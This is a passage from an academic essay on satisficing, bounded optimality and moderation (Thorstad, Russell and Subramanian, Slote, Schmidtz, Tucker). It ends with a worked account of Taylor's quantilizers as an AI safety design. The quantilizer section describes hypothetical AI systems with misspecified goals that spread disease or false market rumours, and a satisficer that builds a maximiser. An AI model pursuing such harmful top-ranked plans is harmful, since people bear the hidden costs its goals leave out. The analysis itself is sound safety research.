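One response is mathematical. In work that Thorstad describes, the economist Barton Lipman (1991) builds the whole tower of problems and shows that it settles down to a single limiting problem after a typically uncountable number of steps. This problem contains every option at every level, both actions and ways of deliberating. A rational chooser takes the best option in it. If that option is "satisfice over hotel rooms", then satisficing is rational, and so is booking the room it leads to. Another kind of proof shows that, from some level upwards, optimising at any level would lead the chooser to the same action, so she can ignore the higher levels.

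Where their conditions hold, these results answer the worry that the regress leaves nothing rational to do. The conditions can be severe. One proof of the second kind, by Philippe Mongin, works only if the chooser's way of deliberating leads to the same action whatever the facts are, which is seldom a sensible way to deliberate. The results also don't make anyone's search easier. No tenant can work through an uncountable hierarchy of decision problems, so the limiting problem is at most a standard by which a theorist could judge her choice. Finding the answer still takes effort that the model doesn't count.

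Thorstad's own solution is to judge the action and the deliberation separately. An action is rational if no other available action has higher expected value. A way of deliberating is rational if no other way has higher expected value, counting the effort each takes. The two verdicts can differ. In his example, a person booking a hotel for a conference wants a room under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. She passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and ends up in a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. Thorstad would say that she deliberated rationally but booked the wrong room.

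In a later paper that Thorstad quotes, Simon took the opposite view, that behaviour is rational in the relevant sense if it comes from appropriate deliberation. The booking would then be beyond criticism. Thorstad objects that the person who made it would probably change it if someone showed her the two rooms side by side, and wouldn't defend it by pointing out how sensibly she had chosen. The economist Frank Knight had gone further in 1921, saying that when deliberation costs more than it is worth, the rational thing to do is to be irrational. Judging the deliberation and the act separately keeps what is plausible in this remark and removes the paradox, since the deliberation is rational and the act is irrational.

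The regress is then much less of a problem, because a person doesn't need one answer that covers every level at once. Thorstad thinks people probably face only the first few levels, since they can't deliberate at the higher ones. If someone could deliberate at the twelfth level, doing nothing there might well be best. People also don't have to do calculations at the levels they do face. Much of the time they seem to decide whether to think harder from a feeling that an answer is right or might be wrong.

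This account explains well why the regress doesn't make rational choice impossible, but it only moves the search cost from the assessment of the hotel room to the assessment of how the traveller looked for one. It also gives her no way to find out which way of looking is best. Thorstad's standard is a maximising one, but he intends it for judging procedures and doesn't suggest that people should choose them by calculation.

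### Letting the designer optimise

If the person choosing doesn't have time to optimise her own deliberation, perhaps someone else can do it for her beforehand. Russell and Subramanian developed this idea for artificial intelligence in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They note that computation takes time, so a chess program that would eventually find the perfect move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find it. An obvious remedy was to add a second process to decide which computations are worth doing. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed something like this in 1971 under the name "type II rationality", which means maximising expected value while accounting for the costs of deliberation. But the second process also takes time, and its problem is often harder than the original one.

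Russell and Subramanian therefore ask which program is best, rather than which action or piece of deliberation. Let *M* be a machine, *E* the range of situations it may meet, with their probabilities, and *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) the expected value of what happens when *M* runs program *l* in those situations. A machine is bounded-optimal if its program has the highest *V* of all the programs *M* can run. Slow thinking automatically counts against a program, because what happens in the meantime affects the result. If the machine's memory is limited, at least one bounded-optimal program must exist, because only a finite number of programs will fit. The best program need not reason about its own reasoning.

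Their main example is a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. It has several procedures for reading a postcode, each with a running time *t* and a quality *q*, the expected value of acting on its answer. If each second of running time lowers that value by the same amount *c*, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest *q* − *ct*. This applies the optimiser's reply, but the designer does the subtraction once, so the machine never has to. If there is a known deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that can finish in time.

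When the next letter may arrive at any moment, the best program usually runs a quick, rough procedure first and slower, more accurate ones afterwards, so that the machine has some answer ready whenever it has to act. Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter with forty neural networks to choose from, each slower and more accurate than the one before. At six letters a minute, the rate at which both did best, the optimised sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

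They contrast this with earlier work on satisficing. Simon and others had calculated the best aspiration level for some problems, but only the level could vary, and the chooser's procedure stayed the same. A designer who can change the whole program may find one that does better than satisficing at any aspiration level, as the sequence of networks shows.

This approach also takes work from the designer, who has to know how good each procedure is, how long it takes and how often letters arrive, and then compute the best sequence. Russell and Subramanian prove that the designer can learn the procedures and their quality from examples and still, with high probability, end up close to the best program, but they leave learning the running times and arrival times for later work. The value *V* doesn't include the designer's own effort, so how long to spend looking for a good program remains an open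 question.

Moving the work to the design stage can still save time overall. If designing the sorter takes 1,000 hours and the machine then sorts ten million letters, the design takes about a third of a second per letter. Someone selling one house can't spread the work over many decisions. For a single decision in a single situation, as Russell and Subramanian note, their standard is equivalent to Good's, and the old difficulty returns. The optimiser's reply therefore works best for choices that recur many times under stable conditions, where it is also easiest to learn the probabilities needed to calculate the reservation value.

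### A chooser who can't ask when to stop

Ortega and Braun avoid the regress by using a simpler agent that can't reason about its own limits. It samples options at random, remembers the best one, and stops when its time or energy runs out. They compare this to drawing numbered balls from an urn, putting each one back and remembering the highest number. If *F*(*v*) is the chance that a single draw is no higher than *v*, the chance that the best of *m* draws is no higher than *v* is *F*(*v*)ᵐ. More draws make a high number more likely, but each additional draw adds less.

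In one example, the balls carry numbers from 1 to 10, mostly near the middle of the range, and each draw costs 0.02. The average result, net of cost, is highest at 35 draws. Without calculating anything, an agent that happens to have the resources for 35 draws does as well as any agent of this kind can.

An observer can describe the agent as if it were optimising. Let *p*₀(*x*) be the probability that it would pick option *x* without searching, and *U*(*x*) the value of that option. Ortega and Braun represent the probability of picking *x* after a search as proportional to *p*₀(*x*)*e*^(β*U*(*x*)), where β stands for the agent's resources. When β is zero, the agent picks as it would have without searching, and as β grows, it becomes increasingly certain to pick the best option. These probabilities maximise expected value minus a cost for moving away from *p*₀. Ortega and Braun also prove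 that, for a large number of samples, taking the best one gives nearly the same probabilities as a formula of this kind. So the trade-off between value and search cost is in the observer's equations, and the agent only has to draw samples until it can't draw any more.

This stops the regress for the agent, but it doesn't settle how many draws the agent should have. The figure of 35 comes from someone who knew the distribution of the balls and the cost of a draw, the same information that the reservation value requires. An agent with resources for 300 draws would use them all and spend six points on the search, when no ball is worth more than ten. Unlike a satisficer, the agent keeps drawing after a 10 has come up, and it stops with a 3 in hand if its resources run out. Ortega and Braun give the example of a program whose answer keeps improving for as long as it runs. The user interrupts it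 when she assumes that the answer will be good enough.

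## Slote's case: enough can be a reason in itself

Michael Slote thinks a person can rationally turn down a better option that is in front of her and free to take, because what she already has may be enough. Search costs can explain why she would stop looking before she has found the best option, but not why she would refuse a better one that is already available. Slote argued for his view in a 1984 symposium with Philip Pettit, two lectures the following year and his book *Beyond Optimizing* (1989).

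In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote (1985) imagines an office worker in the middle of the afternoon. She had a good lunch and is neither hungry nor full. Next to her desk is a refrigerator of free snacks, and she knows she would enjoy one. She isn't on a diet, or too busy to eat, or worried about spoiling her dinner. She leaves the snacks alone because she is fine as she is.

Metapsychology's *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a review of a collection of essays, sets out two conditions that the example must meet, using the case of Kate, who declines some chocolates. Kate must have no other reason to avoid them, such as her health or her work, and she must believe she would gain by eating them. If either condition failed, declining them might simply be the best choice for her.

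Slote's moderate person wants more up to a point, and would choose great wealth over dire poverty. An ascetic, by contrast, tries within limits to have as little enjoyment as possible. The moderate person also differs from the ancient Epicureans, who recommended modest desires as a way to get more pleasure over a lifetime, because the office worker isn't being moderate for the sake of anything else.

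### Declining what the search has already found

In Slote's 1984 paper, a hotel manager offers a free cabin to a family whose car has broken down outside. She stops her search early, choosing the first empty cabin she finds that suits them. She then sub-maximises by deciding not to send them a special dinner, because she thinks they are well enough off without it.

Simon's theory covers the manager's choice of cabin but not her decision about the dinner, because she doesn't know of a better cabin but does know that the family would be better off with the dinner. Simon's house seller, who takes the highest of the day's offers, wouldn't pass up a known improvement. Slote presents the snack example as going beyond Simon's theory.

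The manager saves some time by taking the first suitable cabin, but the office worker saves almost nothing by leaving the snack, because Slote has stipulated that it is free and within reach, and she already knows that she would enjoy it. His kind of moderation can therefore be right even when the chooser has found, evaluated and ranked every option and has no more searching to avoid.

A snack is such a small benefit that the office worker may not think of going without it as a loss. Slote therefore turns to fairy tales, where more is at stake. A hero who may wish for anything asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for the rest of their lives. The wish-granter asks whether he wouldn't like more, but he sticks to his request. He admits that more would make him better off, but he doesn't want it. Slote points out that fairy tales, though full of lessons about human folly, don't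 usually treat this wish as foolish.

Stories like this one often punish people who ask for too much, which may affect how readers react to modest wishes. Slote answers that readers would find the wish reasonable even if the hero had no evidence of that danger. That may be true, but it is hard to check because few people meet the story without having heard others like it.

### Pettit's two theses

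Pettit argued in the symposium that by-products can justify satisficing. For example, it may make decisions easier to compute, or form part of a habit of moderation that does the person good. He also argued that satisficing is irrational without some such benefit. Someone who ranks A above B and takes B may have a reason for taking B, since it is good enough, but she has no reason for taking B rather than A.

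Schmidtz makes the same objection with a house seller who gets two offers on the same day, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000. The seller prefers the larger offer, but either would satisfy him. He can't defend taking $200,000 by saying that it is satisfactory, because $210,000 is satisfactory too.

One of Slote's replies is that people don't always need a reason to choose one option over another. He had read somewhere that Arthur Balfour, the British politician, once spent twenty minutes trying to decide between two staircases that led to the same party. Balfour could have taken either without being irrational. But the staircases were equally good, and the hero of the fairy tale doesn't think that comfort and great wealth are equally good for him.

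Schmidtz considers a similar defence, in which a woman grabs a blouse from her wardrobe without being able to say why she took that one. If she is late for a train, it makes sense to choose on impulse, because comparing blouses would take time. But if she has already compared them, being late gives her no reason to take the worse one.

Slote's better reply is that the moderate person does have a reason for taking B. She is reluctant to go far beyond what she needs, and great wealth would do that. This meets Schmidtz's objection because it distinguishes between two satisfactory fortunes, only one of which is far more than she needs. Someone who always wants the most won't find this reason persuasive, but Slote thinks it is still real, just as reasons to help others are real even if an egoist is indifferent to them.

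*We Are Optimizers*, an essay defending optimisation, objects that this makes it too easy for a choice to count as rational. If a reason is good whenever the person accepts it, then a man going blind from overwork is rational to keep working as long as he wants only the greatest possible wealth. The objection would be decisive if Slote had no other support for his reason, but he also tries to show that nearly everyone accepts it, including people who would never turn down a fortune.

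### Two newspapers

Slote's example is a choice between one free copy of the morning paper and two. Many people would take one, even if a second copy would be no trouble to carry and nobody else would go without. Slote thinks they take one because they don't need two. Since they would be equally well off either way, not needing a second copy must be a reason in itself.

A critic could accept this and still say that lack of need only breaks ties. It could decide between one newspaper and two, but it could never justify giving up something that would make a person better off. Slote finds this position unstable and compares it to the utilitarianism of the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who let equality decide between actions only when they produced the same total happiness. In Slote's view, either equality matters in itself, in which case it should sometimes outweigh a little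 happiness, or it doesn't matter and shouldn't even break ties.

The comparison makes it plausible that lack of need has some weight, but not that it has much. A reason that outweighs the pleasure of a snack might be far too weak to outweigh the benefits of a fortune. The newspaper example can't show how strong the reason is, because nothing is at stake in it.

Slote illustrates another reason for moderation with a hotel guest. A nervous new employee offers to swap the guest's newspaper for an identical copy, and the guest says he is doing fine with the one he has. For Slote, the guest is acting on the fact that his present situation is already satisfactory. This differs from refusing something he doesn't need, since he does need a newspaper. The office worker can give both reasons, because she doesn't need a snack and is fine without one. The hero can say only that he doesn't need a fortune,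 because either wish would change his life.

### Better for her, or the better thing to do

Slote also considers whether the moderate person is weak-willed. On the philosopher Donald Davidson's account, a weak-willed person intentionally does one thing while believing it would be better to do another. The hero might seem to fit this description, because he asks for less than the great wealth he believes would be better for him. Slote answers that the act that would leave the hero better off need not be the better act. A woman who gives up her own comfort to help others may believe she did the best thing she could, even though she is worse off. A moderate person may believe the same about making a modest wish.

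This means the hero isn't weak-willed, but it also narrows Slote's claim. The hero sub-maximises his own well-being by turning down what would be best *for him*, but he doesn't turn down what he considers the best thing to do.

*We Are Optimizers* turns this into a general argument against sub-maximisation. Anyone who defends the lesser option has to give a reason that makes up the whole difference in value between the options. If the reason does, that option is at least as good as the other. Suppose the snack would bring the office worker five points of enjoyment. If being fine as she is counts for six points, leaving the snack is the best choice. If it counts for only four, she should eat the snack. It isn't rational for her to take the worse option in either case.

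Slote would reject this way of adding up reasons. He compares it to saying that a man who dies to save others was seeking his own greatest good because he strongly preferred that they live. Almost nobody accepts that argument, and Slote thinks it is no better when applied to moderation. The office worker may prefer not to have more than she needs, but acting on that preference doesn't bring her more well-being than the snack would.

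That is a good answer to someone who claims that moderate people are secretly getting the most for themselves. But an optimiser can drop that claim and say that well-being is only one of the values she adds up. The question is then whether every reason for an act is a value to be added up. The philosopher Mark van Roojen argues in *The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought* that satisficing is defensible only if some reasons don't involve maximising value of any sort. A promise might give a reason of this kind, since people usually keep a promise because they made it, not to maximise promise-keeping. If "I don't need it" works the same way, the office worker has a reason to leave the snack that isn't an extra benefit to weigh against the enjoyment.

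Schmidtz allows that a person may want moderation for itself and choose the more moderate of two satisfactory options for that reason. He and Slote can therefore approve of many of the same choices, but they disagree about whether moderation needs further support. In *Beyond Optimizing*, Slote describes a woman who wants to be a really fine lawyer like her mother, but not the best lawyer she could be. He thinks this may make sense even if she isn't protecting some other part of her life. Schmidtz replies that we need to explain why it seems to make sense. He suggests that modest ambitions might leave her more time for her children, or that matching her mother might be a more concrete and realistic goal than becoming the best.

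These are benefits to her life as a whole, and in Schmidtz's view nothing competes with the global aim of making her life go as well as possible. Slote rejects this assumption. He thinks a person may be satisfied with a good enough life, just as she may be satisfied with a good enough afternoon. Schmidtz can explain why moderation within one part of life is often useful, but that doesn't show that a person must want the best possible life overall.

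### The cases with every reason counted

The fairy-tale wish doesn't clearly test Slote's claim. If the hero can name any sum, there may be no best wish, just as there was no best day for the immortal to drink his wine. Slote also notes that a person who doesn't know how much good extra money would do him can't tell which sum is best. In that situation, many philosophers would let him pick a high figure arbitrarily. A proper test needs the wish-granter to offer a definite choice, such as $2 million or $20 million.

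A hero who takes $2 million might fear that a fortune would corrupt him or that asking for more would offend the wish-granter. Pettit suggested reasons like these, and Slote agrees that they would make the smaller wish the best one for the hero. But Slote rightly sees no ground for insisting that they are always present. Without them, though, the modest wish is much less attractive. And if other people's good counts among the hero's reasons, he has a strong reason to ask for the other $18 million, since he could give it away.

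In Slote's house-selling example, the seller gets a firm offer that he considers good enough, from a buyer who doesn't expect an answer for several days. The seller's agent advises him to wait, since a higher offer may arrive and the present one is safe. The seller accepts at once, giving up only a chance of more money. Schmidtz suspects this seems sensible because turning down a satisfactory offer in a real market is risky. If Slote stipulates that there is no risk, he can't assume that accepting at once is still sensible.

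Slote makes his case harder to defend by conceding that if the seller had firm offers of both $80,000 and $90,000, he might well take the $90,000, since he can't be sure that he will never need the extra money. But suppose there is a one-in-five chance that someone will offer $90,000 while he waits. Waiting is then worth $2,000 to him on average, and his uncertainty about what he may need is a reason to wait too. Slote replies that holding out for more can be a kind of grubbing, whereas accepting a higher offer that has already been made is not. This may be a fair criticism of someone who haggles for weeks, but it is hard to apply to someone who only has to delay a telephone call.

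The hotel manager's case is different because she is deciding how well off other people will be. If the dinner would mean extra work for the cook, or would be unfair to paying guests, she has an ordinary reason not to send it. If sending it would burden nobody, withholding it looks more mean than moderate. She can decline a second dessert because she doesn't need it, but it would be odd for her to say that a stranded family doesn't need a good dinner. Slote claims only that ordinary morality wouldn't condemn her in such a case. She may have done everything she owed the family and still be unable to say why she didn't send the dinner.

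*We Are Optimizers* considers a holiday described by the philosopher Patricia Greenspan. She was on the Italian Riviera and could have gone to Rome, where she would have been happier despite the trouble of getting there, but she was content to stay. The essay supposes that she had seven days left, and that a day was worth 10 points on the Riviera and 12 in Rome. Travelling would take a day and subtract 2 points for the trouble. Rome would then come to 6 × 12 − 2 = 70 points, the same as seven days on the Riviera, so she would have lost nothing by staying.

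The sum usefully shows that a little trouble can turn what looks like sub-maximisation into a tie. But it changes the example, since Greenspan said that she would have been happier in Rome even with the trouble included. If the trouble were one point less, Rome would be ahead by 71 to 70, and the original question would arise again.

### A reason that permits but doesn't require

Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, argues that the two sides have often been talking about different things. In what he calls motivated submaximization, a person aims for as much of some good as possible but accepts less because something else counts against taking the most. She might refuse to violate someone's rights, for example, or put her family ahead of strangers. In radical satisficing, she wants only a certain amount of the good, purely for its own sake, and chooses the lesser option because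 it provides that amount.

Tucker thinks that Slote's examples are closer to motivated submaximization. In *Beyond Optimizing*, the moderate person always has some reason to choose what is best for her, and chooses it unless another reason, such as lack of need, counts against it. Tucker lists James Dreier among the writers who seem to defend satisficing, but Dreier also defends only motivated submaximization. Henry Richardson, a critic of satisficing, accepts that a person may settle for less of one good to get the most of another, or when no common scale ranks the two. Neither point would justify turning down a better option simply because one has enough.

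Pettit's objection to that person assumes that a reason to take the better option must be answered by a reason against it. Tucker questions this by separating two things a reason can do. It can *justify* a choice, making it appropriate unless something counts against it. It can also *require* a choice, making any other choice inappropriate unless something counts against the requirement. The pain of an operation, for example, requires a person to refuse it unless there is a good reason to have it. If some reasons justify without requiring, people may ignore them without an excuse.

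Tucker then describes how a defender of radical satisficing could use this. Below the level at which a person is well off, the fact that an option is better both justifies and requires choosing it. Above that level, it only justifies the choice. If $2 million is enough for the hero to be well off, he must choose it over poverty, but he may choose either $2 million or $20 million. He needs no reason against the larger sum, because the smaller one is good enough to justify his choice and nothing requires him to take more.

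The difficulty is explaining why the requirement stops at that level. *We Are Optimizers* imagines a seller with five firm offers, each 20% higher than the one before. He knows all five, and only the price matters to him. If he prefers the fourth offer to the third because it is higher, the same reason favours the fifth over the fourth. On the view Tucker describes, the seller can say that only the fourth and fifth are good enough. But he then has to explain, in terms of price alone, why he must take the 20% increase from the third offer to the fourth but may turn down the 20% increase from the fourth to the fifth. If the fourth offer were the lowest that would pay off his debts, that might explain it, but then something other than the price would matter.

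Tucker thinks that critics of radical satisficing have assumed that any reason that helps justify a choice also helps require it, and that defenders haven't yet given a good argument for the view. He doesn't claim to have proved that radical satisficing is ever appropriate. Slote's account of moderation has more support because it gives the chooser a reason for wanting less, but an optimiser can try to count that reason in favour of the lesser option.

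If Slote is right, a person who chooses less than the best doesn't have to justify this by the time or effort she saved. Pettit's view is that she needs some such benefit to make up for what she gives up, and that once she has finished searching, she can no longer appeal to the time or effort of searching.

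## The case for quantilizers: choose at random from the top fraction

Simon's satisficer stops short of the best to save effort, and Slote's moderate person does so because she has enough. Jessica Taylor's reason is that the method of ranking options may be wrong, and the errors may matter most at the top of the list.

Taylor's AAAI-16 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, is about machines that maximise expected utility, which is the expected value of a function that gives each outcome a number. People have to write this utility function, and they may leave out things they care about. MIRI gives the example of a machine whose goal is to cure cancer. If its utility function counts only cancer, a plan to lower cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness might score very well.

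Designers can add missing items to the utility function only if they have thought of them. Taylor's proposal doesn't require a list of what is missing, because it relies on how people behave. People who try to reduce cancer hardly ever do it by spreading another disease, so a base distribution that reflects what people do will give this plan very little probability, however high its score. MIRI describes the resulting machine as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The utility function leads it to better plans than a person would usually choose, and the base distribution makes strange plans unlikely.

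### Five strategies and a cut-off

Suppose an investment firm has a machine that can follow one of five strategies. The machine's utility function is the estimated profit, and its base distribution is how often the firm's human traders follow each strategy. The last column shows what a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would do.

| Strategy | Estimated profit | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability |
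|---|---|---|---|
| Spread a false rumour and trade on it | $200,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Research small companies and buy their shares | $90,000 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Research large companies and buy their shares | $60,000 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Buy a fund that tracks the whole market | $40,000 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Keep the money in cash | $10,000 | 0.30 | 0 |

The quantilizer starts at the top of the list and works down until it has covered 0.1 of the base probability. The rumour and the small companies together account for 0.05. The large companies have a probability of 0.15, but there is room for only 0.05 of it, so the quantilizer keeps that part and drops the two strategies below. It then divides the probabilities it has kept by 0.1 so that they add up to 1.

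Let *B*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. In Carey's definition, *Q*(*a*) is *B*(*a*)/*q* for an action above the cut-off and 0 for an action below it. The action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability.

If several actions have the same estimated utility at the cut-off, Carey lets the designer put them in any order. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. If the firm's traders split their large-company purchases between banks (0.10) and airlines (0.05), and both had the same estimated profit, the quantilizer would buy bank shares a third of the time and airline shares a sixth of the time.

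At *q* = 1 the machine behaves just like the human traders, and at *q* = 0.01 or below it spreads the rumour every time. It only does things that some trader at the firm would do, so it never breaks into the exchange's computers, however profitable that might be.

### At most 1/*q* times the hidden cost

An action above the cut-off becomes exactly 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The straddling action can't gain more than that, since the quantilizer may keep only part of its probability, and actions below the cut-off become impossible. So for every action,

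*Q*(*a*) ≤ *B*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *h*(*a*) be the hidden cost of action *a*, meaning the loss that the utility function leaves out. Hidden costs can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *B*(*a*)*h*(*a*).

The left-hand side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of drawing an action from the base distribution. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% therefore has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and one that chooses from the top 1% has at most a hundred times as much. The proof works for any non-negative *h*, so nobody has to know which actions are harmful or what the harm is.

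Suppose spreading the rumour would cost the firm $400,000 in fines and compensation that are not included in the estimated profit, and the other strategies have no hidden cost. A maximiser spreads the rumour and loses $200,000 overall. The human traders average $37,600 in estimated profit and $4,000 in hidden costs, for a net profit of $33,600. The quantilizer averages $86,000 in estimated profit and $40,000 in hidden costs, for a net profit of $46,000. Its average hidden cost is ten times the traders', the maximum possible under the guarantee, because the only harmful strategy is at the top of the list.

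The guarantee also limits the chance of a disaster. If drawing from the base distribution leads to disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes one at most one time in 10,000, since 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001. This limit holds whether the danger comes from one action or from thousands. A maximiser has no such limit, because it always takes the top-ranked action, even if that action is sure to cause a disaster.

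One in 10,000 is a ceiling, and the real risk may be much lower. If all the dangerous actions rank in the bottom 99%, the quantilizer never takes any of them. But the ceiling is only useful when the base distribution is fairly safe. If people cause the disaster one time in a hundred, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 might cause it every time.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems in designing AI agents, compares this to choosing from a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, someone who picks at random will very probably get a good one, even without trusting any particular apple. If there are 10,000 apples and she picks at random from the shiniest tenth, her chance of getting the rotten one is at most one in 1,000. If she always takes the shiniest apple and that one is rotten, she gets it every time.

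Carey explains why we may reasonably expect the hidden cost to be low under a human base distribution. A good teacher can leave something out of her instructions only if she gets it right when she demonstrates the task. The firm doesn't need to write a rule against spreading rumours if its traders hardly ever spread them. If they did so half the time, the base distribution would offer little protection.

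Hidden costs can also come from bad predictions, even if the goal is right. Carey reports that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at quantilizing in 2017, for machines that plan using a learned model of the world. If the model is inaccurate, a plan may look best only because the model overestimates its value. The proof also covers such errors if the hidden cost is defined as the amount of overestimation, provided that this amount is never negative.

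That condition matters because the utility function might also leave out something good. Suppose clients like the market-tracking fund for reasons that don't show up in the estimated profit. The quantilizer never buys it, so the firm loses a benefit that its human traders would have provided. Carey extends the guarantee to cases where no action has a hidden benefit greater than some amount *b*. If the base distribution has an average hidden loss of at most *k*, once benefits are counted, the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most

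*k*/*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*/*q*.

With *k* = $4,000, *b* = $5,000 and *q* = 0.1, the limit is $85,000 rather than $40,000. The quantilizer's loss reaches this limit if the bottom nine-tenths of the distribution has a hidden benefit of $5,000 and the top tenth has a hidden loss of $85,000. The traders then lose only $4,000 on average, because the benefits offset most of the losses, but the quantilizer always chooses from the top tenth. If hidden benefits have no limit, the quantilizer's loss has no limit either.

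### Why no other rule with this guarantee does better

Many rules keep the expected hidden cost to at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, whatever the non-negative hidden cost turns out to be. Taylor proves that, of all these rules, the *q*-quantilizer has the highest expected utility, as measured by the utility function it was given.

To see why, suppose a rule makes one action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution. That action might be the only one with a hidden cost, in which case the rule's expected hidden cost would be more than 1/*q* times the base distribution's, breaking the guarantee. So every rule with the guarantee has to keep the probability of each action *a* at or below *B*(*a*)/*q*. The quantilizer gets the most estimated utility within these limits by giving the top-ranked action as much probability as its limit allows, then the next,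 and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

This also explains why the machine should choose at random. The firm could instead tell it to skip the suspicious strategy at the top and always research large companies, for an estimated profit of $60,000. Human traders choose that strategy 15% of the time, so always choosing it would make it about 6.7 times as likely (1/0.15 ≈ 6.7). A quantilizer with *q* = 0.15 has the same limit on its expected hidden cost, but its average estimated profit is about $77,300. The fixed choice seems safer because everyone knows what is wrong with the rumour. A designer who didn't know where the hidden cost was would have no reason to think that researching large companies was free of it.

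A fixed choice does much worse when there are many options. If the base distribution makes a million plans equally likely, a machine that always follows one of them makes that plan a million times as likely. Carey applies this to machines that score each action on a weighted sum of its estimated utility and how closely it imitates people. Such a machine may avoid obviously strange plans, but if it always takes the highest-scoring action, the hidden harm can still be enormous, and it has no upper limit as the number of possible actions grows and each becomes less likely.

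The theorem says which rule is best for a given *q*, but the designer still has to choose *q*. If she knows that the expected hidden cost under the base distribution is at most *k*, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected estimated utility minus *k*/*q*. For the investment firm, with *k* = $4,000, this gives:

| *q* | Average estimated profit | Limit on average hidden cost | Guaranteed average |
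|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $37,600 | $4,000 | $33,600 |
| 0.5 | $53,200 | $8,000 | $45,200 |
| 0.2 | $73,000 | $20,000 | $53,000 |
| 0.1 | $86,000 | $40,000 | $46,000 |
| 0.05 | $112,000 | $80,000 | $32,000 |
| 0.01 | $200,000 | $400,000 | −$200,000 |

The best guarantee comes at *q* = 0.2. Below that, the limit on hidden cost rises faster than the estimated profit. If *k* were $30,000, the firm would get its best guarantee from *q* = 1, which means copying its traders exactly.

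Carey's version of the theorem uses this combined guarantee. For any rule that chooses only actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution, some quantilizer has a guaranteed average at least as high. A rule that sometimes takes an action with zero probability has no guarantee, because the base distribution gives no information about that action's hidden cost.

The designer in this theorem knows only the base distribution, the estimated utilities and a limit on the average hidden cost, and she prepares for the worst hidden cost that fits those facts. If she knows more, she may be able to do better. For example, a firm that knows the rumour is the only strategy with a hidden cost can ban it and maximise over the rest, which earns $90,000 with no hidden cost. The theorem also applies only to a single choice.

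Taylor suggests that designers could improve the trade-off between usefulness and risk by limiting the machine's impact only within a chosen domain. MIRI calls this "targeted-impact" quantilization and says it might secure more of the benefits of maximising without a proportional increase in risk.

### Sampling instead of ranking everything

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. One difficulty is that an exact quantilizer has to rank the whole base distribution, and nobody can list every possible research plan for curing cancer. A machine may still be able to sample plans from a base distribution, for example with a model that imitates people, and score those samples.

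If the designer knows where the cut-off is, the machine can draw one action at a time and take the first that reaches it. Suppose the investment machine draws strategies with the traders' probabilities and accepts the first with an estimated profit of at least $60,000. One draw in five passes. Of those, 5% are the rumour, 20% small companies and 75% large companies, the same probabilities that a quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 would give them. To get *q* = 0.1, the machine could reject large companies two times in three and draw again.

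This machine is also an absolute-level satisficer. MIRI calls quantilizing a formalisation of satisficing, and the two rules coincide here, but only because the machine draws its options at random from the base distribution. A satisficer that gets its options some other way, or works out its own plan, may choose a very strange option that happens to meet the required level.

One such plan would be to build a maximiser, which MIRI points out could be a good way to satisfice because a maximiser is very likely to reach whatever level the satisficer has set. It is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would almost never hand a decision to a maximiser, that action has a very low base probability, and a quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times as likely as they are to take it.

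A designer who doesn't know the cut-off can estimate it from samples. The machine draws *n* actions from the base distribution, ranks them and picks one at random from the best *m*. Each draw produces action *a* with probability *B*(*a*), and the machine picks that draw with probability at most 1/*m*. Over all *n* draws, the chance that it takes *a* is therefore at most (*n*/*m*)*B*(*a*). If it picks from the best 100 of 1,000 samples, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution, which is the same limit as for an exact quantilizer with *q* = 0.1.

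Best-of-*n* is the case where *m* = 1, so the machine draws *n* actions and takes the one that scores highest. No action becomes more than *n* times as likely as it is under *B*, because the machine can take *a* only if at least one of the *n* draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most *nB*(*a*).

So best-of-10 has the same limit as an exact quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, but unlike the quantilizer, it goes below the cut-off whenever all ten samples fall short. If there are many actions and none is very common, that happens about 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. At the investment firm, best-of-10 buys the market-tracking fund 11% of the time, which the quantilizer never does. It spreads the rumour 9.6% of the time and has an average estimated profit of about $80,400, compared with 10% and $86,000 for the quantilizer.

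Drawing more samples makes best-of-*n* more likely to spread the rumour at the investment firm. It does so 63% of the time with 100 samples and almost always with 1,000. A machine that picks at random from the best tenth of its samples spreads the rumour about 10% of the time, whether it draws 1,000 samples or a million. With more samples, this machine's choices come closer to those of the exact quantilizer, while best-of-*n* comes closer to maximising over everything the base distribution includes.

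## What must be known before an option can be called good enough

How many options someone must examine before calling one good enough depends on whether that means reaching a fixed score, coming close to the best option's score, or ranking near the top. A machine that samples actions at random can find one that ranks near the top without examining most of the others. But a tenant who wants a flat worth at least 90% of the best one in the city can't skip most of the viewings if she has only a list of addresses, must view a flat to learn how good it is, and learns nothing about the other flats from each viewing.

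### When a small benefit isn't enough

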